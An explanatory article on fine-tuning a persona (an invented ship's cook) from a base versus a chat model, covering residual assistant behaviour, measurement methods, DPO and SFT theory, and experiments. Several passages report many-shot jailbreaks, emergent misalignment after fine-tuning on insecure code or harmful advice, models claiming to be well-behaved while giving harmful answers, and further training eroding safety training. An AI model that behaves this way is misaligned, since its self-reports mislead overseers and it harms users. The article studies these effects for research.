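# What remains of the assistant when a persona is fine-tuned on a chat model rather than a base model

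## Base models, chat models and the persona added to them

Persona fine-tuning further trains a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model speaks as a chosen character without being instructed to. The character, or persona, has a name, a self-description, a style and values. Developers use persona fine-tuning to create game characters, companions, tutors and simulated customers.

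Persona training starts from a saved model, called the starting checkpoint, and developers can often choose between a base model and a chat model. A base model has only learned to predict text. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and answer as an AI assistant (many papers call it an "instruct" or "instruction-tuned" model). The chat model is convenient because it can already hold a conversation, but some of its assistant behaviour may remain after persona training. This remaining behaviour is called the residue. For example, the character may say that it is a language model, write like a help page, or drop the role under pressure from a user.

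### How a base model becomes an assistant

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to predict the next token in text from web pages, books and code, trillions of tokens in all. The right prediction depends on who is writing, since a forum complaint continues differently from a politician's speech. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken a base model to an author who has to model many characters, and none of those characters is the default.

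Suppose someone types only "How do I keep bread fresh on a long voyage?" The line looks like the start of a forum post, so a base model is likely to continue the post with something such as "We leave on Tuesday and last time it was green by day five." A chat model replies with advice, probably as a list. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a real example from Ministral-3-3B, a small open model, in which the base version continues the instruction as text and the chat version answers it.

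Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. InstructGPT, an early chat model, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, according to Barolo. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) counts 939,344 prompts in the SFT data for OLMo 2, an open model family. Later stages train the model towards the replies that people prefer, or reward it for answers that a program can check. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a single "voice", which gives much the same reply to the same prompt, in a consistent manner. The resulting model has a strong assistant prior, meaning that it puts a high probability on speaking as an AI assistant before the conversation has given any sign of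 who is speaking.

A chat model plays the assistant without being prompted to, but a base model can also do so if given a suitable prompt. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let the model continue the pattern.

### The chat template

Base models and chat models both work by continuing a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. A conversation therefore has to be turned into a single string before the model can process it. The chat template is the set of special markers that separates the user's text from the model's. Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B labels every turn with the speaker's role. If a programmer leaves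 out the marker that opens the model's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message, much as a base model would.

In many chat templates, the marker that opens the model's turn contains the word "assistant", and post-training has taught the chat model to produce assistant text straight after it. Persona training has to overwrite that learned response. A base model has had little or no such training on the marker. A developer whose base model has no template can copy one from another model's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) with a function documented in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*.

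### Training a ship's cook

A developer might want a model that always speaks as Joost, an invented cook on a cargo ship who has spent thirty years at sea, speaks curtly and cannot forgive waste.

With SFT, the developer collects a few thousand exchanges in which Joost answers, and training raises the probability of each token in his replies. The examples contain only Joost's replies and don't mark the assistant's way of answering as wrong, so the assistant's replies become less likely only because Joost's become more likely.

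Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For the bread question, the preferred reply might be "Freeze the dough. Bake every second day. Stale ends go in the soup." The rejected reply might be a numbered list of storage tips with an offer of further help. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to a reference model. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, so the choice between a base and a chat model affects the training objective itself. The formula for DPO's optimum shows exactly how the result depends on the reference.

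LoRA, which works with either SFT or DPO, keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to the model's layers. A LoRA version of Joost built on a chat model therefore still contains all of the assistant's original weights, and removing the added matrices restores the assistant.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to train 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious one, into three small chat models, first with DPO and then with SFT. For the DPO pairs, a larger model playing the persona wrote the preferred replies, and the rejected ones were the ordinary replies of the model being trained. The SFT data was 12,000 transcripts in which the DPO-trained model described itself or talked with a copy of itself. Because the experiment included no base models, it cannot show how the same data would have affected one.

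### Identity, style and reversion

People who complain that "the assistant is still in there" may mean quite different things.

One is a statement of identity, as when a passenger asks Joost whether the pea soup needs salt and he answers, "I'm a language model, so I can't taste it, but put the ham bone in early and you won't need any." He gives the advice in the cook's voice but describes himself as the assistant would. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) met this mixture often enough to score it separately from full role-play. They called a reply "somewhat role-playing" if it showed some traits of the role but still identified as an AI. Whether such a statement is an error depends on the persona. It would be an error for Joost, but the sarcastic character of Maiya and colleagues is described as a sarcastic *assistant*, so it is still in role when it remarks in one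 reply that it is "just a language model".

Another is assistant style. A deckhand asks what to eat when seasick, and Joost replies: "Great question! In my thirty years at sea, a few options have stood out: 1. Dry crackers. 2. Ginger tea. 3. Small sips of water. Everyone is different, so consider speaking to a doctor. In short, keep it light and stay hydrated." He still claims to be a cook, but he sounds like a chatbot. Marks and colleagues print a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that shows the same mismatch without any persona training. Asked why humans crave sugar, the model used headings, bold type and bullet points, but wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" as if it were human.

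A model's identity and style can change separately because it learns them from different data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training data as separate chunks, each designed for some behaviour. In OLMo 2's SFT data, the chunk of "hardcoded" prompts, with fixed answers about the model itself, has 240 entries according to the list in *OLMo-Detect*. Most of the other 939,000 or so entries don't identify the speaker, but nearly all of them show how an assistant writes. A few thousand replies written as a cook would probably displace the self-description more easily than the prose habits, though this is a guess from the proportions.

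In reversion, the persona is present at the start of the conversation and gone later. Joost answers five questions about galley stoves in character. Then the passenger writes, "Come on, who are you really?", and the reply is "You're right, I'm an AI assistant. How can I help you today?" Such a challenge is one trigger, and the length of the conversation seems to be another. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chat models as eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Over the dialogues, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers the same models gave without a persona.

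A reversion can also go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent named Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, whose persona text dropped out of the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) after the first turn. Some agents broke character but resumed chatting normally after the user corrected them. When the experimenter asked 18 of these "who am I talking to right now?", one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona text.

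Both experiments used a prompt to give an unmodified chat model its persona. They show what behavior a chat model drifts toward when the persona weakens. They don't show how much of that tendency remains after persona fine-tuning, or whether a base model would have it at all.

### Measuring the residue

The simplest method counts stock phrases such as "as an AI language model". It takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it misses silent reversion and assistant style that avoids those phrases. In one of Fraile Navarro's tests, the experimenter removed the name Paul from the greeting to ten agents that had lost their persona text. None showed any outward sign of reverting, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked.

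Asking "who are you?" catches those cases, but it doesn't test style, and the model may have memorized the persona's answer to that one question. Varying the wording helps. *STEMMA* (2026) includes a question from a user who needs the model's name to manage a subscription, one about a museum exhibit fifty years from now, one with letters missing from the words, and one in logical notation. The answers can also be hard to score. Some of Paul's replies named both the persona and the underlying model, so Fraile Navarro had to add a second coding scheme to record which of the two was speaking as "I".

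Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned a small text model to classify each whole response by which of their 11 personas it most resembled. The plain assistant was not among the choices, so a response written two-thirds in the style of a cook and one-third in the style of the assistant would count as a success.

AI-text detectors estimate whether a human wrote a passage. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used one to test models imitating the human users of a chatbot. Messages from real users scored about 90% likely to be human, while those from chat models prompted to act as users scored between 0 and 3%. The passages were all 50 to 200 tokens long, the length the detector needs to be reliable, so Joost's six-word answers would be too short to test. Such detectors also respond mainly to assistant prose, so text from a model with some other voice could pass as human. When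 a text fails, the score does not show which habit was responsible.

Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each token, given everything before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better. To test Joost, one would collect the talk of real ships' cooks and see how well the model predicts it. The measure never touches what the model itself writes, so a good score is compatible with Joost calling himself a language model at the first question. Kang and colleagues call it a local, token-level probe and pair it with a comparison of whole utterances. It also picks up things unrelated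 to any assistant. Before any persona training, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 98 on real users' messages in the tests of Naous and colleagues, against 26 for the chat version. The base model had been through no assistant training, so the gap probably reflects unfamiliarity with the chat setting.

Finally, a second language model can judge each reply for style, knowledge or staying in character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked their judge against 250 human ratings and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is decent for averages but weak for single replies. The judge is usually also a chat model, so it may rate assistant style as good writing. Maiya and colleagues warn of bias and circularity in their own model-based scoring.

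### The comparison that would settle it

None of these measures alone can show where a residue came from. To find out, one could train Joost into both the base and the chat model of the same family, using the same data, method, settings and chat template, so that only the starting checkpoint differs. Any gap in the scores that held across several runs of each would be due to post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses this logic for a related question. It applies one persona SFT mixture to every pretrained checkpoint, so that later differences can be traced to pretraining. Naous and colleagues varied the starting checkpoint when training models to play a chatbot's human user.

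Holding everything else fixed is difficult. Some model families lack a released base or chat model; Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. In the DPO recipe of Maiya and colleagues, the model being trained writes its own rejected replies. A base model would write stray continuations where a chat model would write assistant answers, so the two runs would learn from different pairs. Using one fixed set of pairs for both runs solves this. The chat template is harder to control, because its markers are familiar to the chat model and possibly new to the base model. A careful experimenter would repeat the test with plain labels such as "Passenger" and "Joost" in place of the markers. The same training settings may also suit one model better than the other, so it would help to score each at several points during training.

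Even a perfect version of this comparison would isolate only the effect of post-training, because base models have already been trained on assistant-style text. Their web data contains assistants' stock phrases, and the developers of Olmo 3 put instruction data into a late, 100-billion-token stage of base training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Training Joost from each of these checkpoints would be a finer test, showing at which stage the residue enters.

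## Why a chat model should leave a trace, and why it might not

In theory, a Joost trained from a chat model should retain more of the assistant than one trained from a base model, for two reasons. A chat model starts with a strong assistant prior, so training has to move it further, and some training methods are designed to keep a model close to its starting checkpoint. The main reason for doubt is that post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and experiments since 2024 have found that a little further training can undo much of post-training's effect.

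### A mixture of speakers

The text before a reply rarely settles who is speaking. Kang and colleagues therefore describe a base model's prediction as an average over all the speakers who might come next:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far, *u* is the next utterance, and *z* is the speaker's state, including personality, emotions, beliefs and goals. The term *p*(*z*|*c*) is the probability of each kind of speaker given the conversation, and *p*(*u*|*c*,*z*) is the probability that such a speaker would produce the utterance.

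As an invented example, suppose that after the question about keeping bread fresh on a voyage, a base model gives a 40% probability to the answer coming from a sailor, 35% to a hobby baker and 25% to a help page. If the sailor would use a numbered list 2% of the time, the baker 10% and the help page 60%, the chance of a list is 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 19%. If post-training raises the help page's probability to 98% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the chance of a list rises to about 59%, even though each source is as likely to use one as before. Persona training then has to move most of the help page's probability back to the sailor.

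According to Kang and colleagues, post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, though context still changes the goal of a reply. This is an idealization. No one can observe *z* directly, and their supporting comparisons of released models measure only the output. The seven chat models in the experiment of Luz de Araujo and colleagues also took on characters when prompted, at least for a while, which would be impossible if the claim were literally true.

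The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives context a larger role. In their description, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what "the Assistant" is like. Each post-training example, an input *x* with a reply *y*, is then evidence that raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it. They explain that many-shot jailbreaks work because a prompt with enough examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests becomes overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

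Persona fine-tuning can be described the same way, as one more round of evidence. But the base model already assigns some probability to the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' "Assistant Axis", a direction in a chat model's internal activations that tracks how assistant-like the model is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. Post-training seems to select a region that already existed after pretraining, so the chat and base checkpoints should differ only in how much probability they assign to the assistant.

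Much of the evidence for the persona selection model came before the theory, which is a weakness. For example, the theory explains that a model trained to write insecure code becomes malicious in other ways because malicious people write such code. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and pointed to a cleaner case in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. The commenter agreed that this result was harder to explain away but still asked for predictions made in advance.

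### What one line from a user can do

The mixture account does make a numerical prediction about reversion. For two possible speakers, the assistant *A* and Joost *J*, Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of text *e*:

$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(J \mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(J)} \times \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid J)}$$

Suppose persona training leaves odds of 1:19 between the assistant and Joost, so the assistant has a 5% chance of answering. A passenger then writes, "Stop the act and summarize this PDF for me." If that line is 50 times as likely in a conversation with an assistant as in one with a ship's cook, the odds become 50:19 and the assistant's chance rises to 72%. If training had left odds of 1:999, the same line would raise the assistant's chance from 0.1% to only 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a persona can look finished and still be fragile. In a test of twenty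 ordinary questions, a developer would expect the assistant to answer once at odds of 1:19 and not at all at 1:999.

The starting checkpoint determines the odds in favor of the assistant before persona training. If the same persona data divided these odds by 361 in both models, a chat model that started at 19:1 would end at 1:19, and a base model that started at about 1:3 would end near 1:999. In real training, the factor may differ between the models, because examples that a model predicts badly produce larger updates. Larger updates to the chat model might therefore bring its odds as low as the base model's, at least on the kinds of questions in the data.

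Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the odds arithmetic on chat models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers suited a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In some runs they also added a vector to the model's internal activations, which in their theory changes the prior odds. They predicted the model's answers by adding the log of the prior odds to the log of the evidence. On vector strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas.

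The persona took over suddenly, as the formula implies. The answers hardly changed over the first examples, flipped quickly around the halfway point and then leveled off. Each example counted for less than the one before, so a long run of in-character replies would protect Joost less than its length suggests. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar shift inside a chat model. As first-person statements from a persona accumulated in the prompt, the model's internal state moved towards that persona, whose share reached 0.96 on average over three personas. Both experiments support the arithmetic, but they used chat models and supplied the persona in the prompt, so they don't show how large the odds are after persona fine-tuning or how they differ between starting checkpoints.

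### A cook, or an assistant playing a cook

When training is treated as evidence, the two-speaker calculation makes it easy to miss that Joost's replies about soup and stoves could come equally well from a ship's cook or from an AI assistant asked to play one. Because the training examples fit both hypotheses equally well, they can't change the odds between them, however many there are.

The starting checkpoint would then determine whether fine-tuning produces a real cook or an assistant acting as one. A chat model has been trained on many conversations in which an assistant takes on a role at a user's request, so it probably becomes the acting assistant. A base model has been trained on far more text by and about real cooks. The two Joosts could give identical replies about bread for months and differ only when someone asks, "Are you an AI?" This is an inference from the persona selection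 model, and Marks and colleagues don't draw it. It also suggests a remedy, which is to add training examples in which Joost is asked that question and answers as a cook. Those examples would fit the real cook much better than an assistant who drops the role when asked.

### How DPO anchors a persona to its reference

DPO's tie to its reference model is a different reason to expect residue. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, derived it from a trade-off between the reward *r* that the trained model π earns for its replies and its distance from the reference:

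$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The setting β is the price of moving away. The solution multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

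*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels when one compares two kinds of reply. If Δ*r* is the difference between their rewards,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\right)$$

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5 against replies that contain "as an AI language model" (again, invented numbers), training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(−5), or about 1/148. If the reference model uses the phrase in 20% of its replies, the trained model uses it in about 1.7 replies per 1,000. If the reference model uses it in 0.1% of replies, the rate falls to about 1 in 150,000. At 10,000 replies a day, passengers would see the phrase about 17 times a day with the first reference model and about once every two weeks with the second.

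Training lowers the odds in both models, but the ratio between them stays at about 250. To bring the chat-based Joost down to the other model's level, the developer would need a reward gap of about 1.05 instead of 0.5, or a lower β. Halving β to 0.05 alone would cut the rate from 1.7 in 1,000 to about 1 in 88,000. The developer therefore partly controls how much residue the anchor leaves.

Real DPO runs can also break free of the anchor. DPO never sees rewards, only pairs of replies, and its loss for one pair is

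$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where *y*⁺ is the preferred reply, *y*⁻ the rejected one, and σ the function that turns log-odds into a probability. If the cook's reply wins every time, as in the character training of Maiya and colleagues, this loss keeps falling as the gap between the replies widens. No finite reward gap satisfies it completely. The formula for the optimum then describes a limit on short or gentle training, and a long run could push the phrase far below the calculated rate.

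### Why plain SFT has no such anchor

SFT's loss is the negative log-probability of the example replies. It is lowest when the model's replies have the same distribution as the examples, whichever checkpoint training started from. With enough data, training and adjustable weights, a base model and a chat model would answer questions like those in the data the same way. If Joost never uses stock phrases in the data, neither model would use them when answering such questions.

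Actual runs stop earlier. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive how each small SFT update changes the probability *S* that a reply belongs to a chosen class, such as safe replies or those in a certain style. One factor in their formula is, in simplified form, *S*(1 − *S*). If the class is replies that sound like the assistant, this factor is 0.25 when *S* is 50%, 0.05 when it is 5% and 0.001 when it is 0.1%. The last traces of the assistant should therefore fade slowly even on familiar questions, and a developer who stops when Joost seems right may leave some behind.

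The loss gives no direct guidance on questions unlike those in the persona data. Suppose all of Joost's examples concern food, ships and weather, and someone asks him to correct a spreadsheet formula. Training has changed weights that this answer also uses, but no example has shown what the answer should be. A chat model was already trained on thousands of similar answers given as an assistant. Under SFT, residue should therefore survive mainly in subjects and situations that the persona data leave out. These are likely to include questions about the speaker's own nature, because people who write data about a cook tend to ask him about cooking.

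Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, offer a possible example. They fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, on six sets of harmful examples, and all six resulting models gave harmful answers well outside their training subject. They then described a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one to each model and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the well-behaved AI in all 150 trials. The security advice model did so even though, on 97% of the test questions, it gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The chat model's self-description seems to have survived a large change in behavior.

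The other three models, trained on financial, medical and sports advice, chose the misaligned AI in 96 to 100% of trials, even though their subjects had just as little to do with the model's own nature. So leaving the model's nature out of the training data doesn't guarantee that traces of the assistant will remain. Training sometimes changes the whole character, as with the bird names, and sometimes only part of it, and nobody has a rule for predicting which will happen. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned only a chat model for these results, so the self-description that survived could come partly from pretraining as well as post-training.

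### Fine-tuning objectives and persona drift

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives with the same data and LoRA settings. They trained chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and legal reasoning. They used "persona drift" to mean growing agreement with statements typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people, which is different from a loss of assistant style.

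In their main test, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most shifts were too small to distinguish from noise until training reached about 400,000 tokens. From there to 800,000 tokens, SFT produced the largest drift, and DPO also produced a clear one. SFT with a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model produced no statistically significant drift at any training length. Neither did ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference between two replies.

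The KL penalty result matches what the anchoring argument predicts. The anchor was useful here because the starting model was a well-behaved assistant and the developers wanted it to stay one. For Joost, the same penalty would work against the persona. The other results fit the argument less well. ORPO has no reference model, yet it kept the model close to where it started, while DPO is supposed to have an anchor and drifted almost like SFT. The DPO formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues print leaves out the reference model, so their DPO runs may not test the anchor.

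The amount of training matters too. A few thousand of Joost's short replies might total 100,000 tokens, and at that length the choice of objective made little difference to drift in this study. But persona data push a model much harder in one direction than school mathematics does, so the choice could start to matter with fewer tokens. Every run began from a chat model, so the study didn't test what the same objectives would preserve in a base model.

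### The case that assistant training wears off

The contrary argument starts from the sizes of the datasets. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that language models are "elastic", meaning that after post-training they tend to return to their pretraining distribution when someone trains them further. They treated a model as a compressor of its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Let *D*₁ be a large dataset such as the pretraining text, *D*₂ a small one such as the post-training data, and *D*₃ a still smaller addition. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses *D*₁ and *D*₂, their theorem states that

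$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the new examples damage the model's fit to the post-training data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more.

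The theorem depends on strong assumptions. All three datasets must have a particular statistical form, and the model must be trained on all three combined, whereas a real developer trains on them one after another. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the experiments.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones ("forward alignment") and later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones ("inverse alignment"). Inverse alignment gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. On the instruction dataset Alpaca, for example, the loss for Llama2-7B was 0.159 from the second checkpoint back to the first and 0.202 in the other direction. Some gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the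 result is indirect evidence that the models are harder to train forward than back.

In a second, more direct test of the return, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the initial training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began, before leveling off. Scores also fell faster at the start in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

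Applied to Joost, the theorem predicts that training on persona data will disturb the assistant's behavior long before it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining. A chat model should lose much of its assistant behavior quickly, and the choice of starting checkpoint might matter little. But Joost's own data are the smallest set of all, so if the developer later trains the model on something else, such as a new menu, it should lose the cook persona before its assistant behavior.

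In a 2026 follow-up, Huang and colleagues question whether the pull is specifically towards pretraining. They fine-tuned base models in one direction, reversed the training, and then repeated the original training. As in the earlier work, reversal quickly brought the models back to their baseline, however long the first stage had lasted. This happened in both directions, with models first trained into harmful behavior returning to good behavior within a few steps of benign training. In their theory, any concentrated distribution resists further change in the same direction but is easily changed back, and narrower training data strengthen the effect. Safety training built on one fixed reply template wore off faster than training on varied replies, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. A Joost trained on very uniform examples could be fragile for the same reason.

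In the third stage, which matters most for residue, Huang and colleagues took reversed models that had all returned to about the baseline score and trained them again on the original data. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned. Earlier training had therefore left a trace that the score didn't show, and they argue that a pull towards pretraining alone can't explain it. A chat model that has become Joost might keep a hidden trace of the assistant in the same way. This trace would speed up later assistant training, but it wouldn't necessarily make Joost revert in a conversation, where the weights don't change.

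Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how far two chat models moved back towards their base models after fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples. They compared examples with large gradients, which change the weights more, to examples with moderate gradients.

| Chat model | Training examples | KL divergence from base model | KL divergence from original chat model |
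|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Large-gradient examples left both models nearer to the base model. Even so, the Llama model remained much closer to the chat model it came from than to the base model, so any elasticity it had didn't return it most of the way. Bach and colleagues found that the large-gradient examples were typically short answers where the chat model would have written at length. Joost's replies are similarly short, so they might weaken the assistant more than a talkative persona's speeches would, though no one in this study trained a persona.

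### Predictions that separate the accounts

None of these studies trained the same persona into both a base and a chat model, so none isolates the effect of the starting model. But their explanations predict different results in experiments a developer could run on Joost.

A simple test is to give the chat-based Joost the spreadsheet problem, or anything else far from his training data. If training selects a whole character, he should answer as a cook, perhaps by telling the passenger to ask the purser. If training changes only what the examples cover, he should give the assistant's tidy list of steps. If elasticity is right, his reply should wander like a base model's text, because the assistant's habits have weakened and nothing has replaced them on this subject.

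A developer could test the mixture account by challenging Joost's identity, adding assistant-like lines to the conversation one at a time and recording the probability of an assistant reply after each. If the account is right, both Joosts should eventually revert to the assistant, with curves of the same shape, but the Joost trained from the base model should need more lines. If that Joost never reverts, however many lines the developer adds, a difference in starting odds isn't enough to explain the result. Elasticity doesn't apply here because it concerns changes to the weights.

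The developer could test the anchor by training four versions with DPO, pairing base or chat starting weights with a base or chat reference model. DPO's optimum depends on the reference and not on the starting weights, so stock phrases should be more common in both versions that use the chat model as reference, including the one that started from the base model. If their frequency follows the starting weights instead, the training stopped well short of the optimum and the anchor is not the main cause of the residue.

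Detecting the hidden trace that Huang and colleagues describe would require retraining. The developer would take a base-derived and a chat-derived Joost that behave alike, train both on a small set of ordinary assistant replies, and count the steps until each sounds like an assistant. For a fair comparison, the replies must come from a different assistant, because the chat model may already have been trained on its own assistant's wording. If the chat-derived Joost took fewer steps, that would mean some of the assistant had survived in the weights even though no conversation had revealed it.

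## Experiments that train the same persona data from both starting points

In four published experiments, researchers trained base models and chat models on the same data to speak as someone other than the assistant. Starting from the base checkpoint worked better in the experiment where the persona was a chatbot's human user, but starting from the chat checkpoint worked slightly better in the one where the persona was a fictional character described in the prompt. The other two experiments are either very small or change more than the starting checkpoint. Here, a "base start" is a persona-trained model that began from the base checkpoint, and a "chat start" is one that began from the chat checkpoint.

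### Training a model to be the human user

Naous and colleagues trained a model to write the human side of a chatbot conversation, so that developers could test assistants on it. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They removed near-duplicates, since a single prompt template accounted for 81,196 conversations, and kept 343,951 English conversations for training. GPT-4o summarized in general terms what each user wanted, such as recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The model learned to write the user's next message from this summary, called the intent, and the conversation so far. It also learned to end the conversation by producing a special token after the assistant's last reply. The training set had 1,047,930 examples.

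They trained all the weights of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, once from the base checkpoint and once from the chat checkpoint. They ran the same six tests on all four resulting models.

| Test | 1B chat start | 1B base start | 8B chat start | 8B base start | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness by an AI-text detector | 53.8 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
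| Ending the conversation at the right point | 45.2 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Word overlap with the intent (lower is better) | 8.4 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Variety of words in first messages | 89.0 | 90.9 | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Keeping the user's role | 91.1 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the intent | 98.0 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 94.7 | – |

The detector result is the clearest sign that some of the assistant remains after fine-tuning. The 8B chat model scored 0.2 when only prompted to act as a user, so fine-tuning removed much of its detectable assistant style. But the fine-tuned chat model still scored 34 points below real users, while the fine-tuned base model scored 10 points below them. The gap between the two models was about as large at 1B.

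The ending score is an F1 score, which rewards a model for stopping where the real user stopped and penalizes it for stopping elsewhere. Assistants rarely have to end a conversation, so a chat start has more to learn. The overlap score measures how many of the model's words, excluding common ones, also appear in the intent summary. Real users never saw these summaries and used few of their words. The chat starts copied about three times as much as the base starts, perhaps because post-training teaches a model to draw on the text of its prompt when answering.

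The last two tests come closer to measuring reversion to the assistant, and on these the models trained from a chat model did as well as those trained from a base model, or better. In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, such as the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A model that slips back into being an assistant will supply one, which a model that stays in the user's role shouldn't do. In the intent test, the assistant can't say who sang a certain song and suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. The model passes if it sticks to its original question.

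Each test used 2,000 questions, so by the usual formula for proportions, the standard error at 8B is about 0.7 points for the difference in role-keeping and 0.6 points for the difference in keeping to the intent. The chat start's 1.5-point lead in role-keeping is therefore borderline, and it disappears at 1B. Its lead in keeping to the intent, 3.1 points at 8B and 4.5 points at 1B, is too large to be sampling noise. Starting from the chat checkpoint therefore left more assistant style in the model without making it more likely to abandon its role. Neither test includes a question about who the model is, and both cover only one reply after the challenge, so they provide little evidence about how the model identifies itself or behaves in long conversations.

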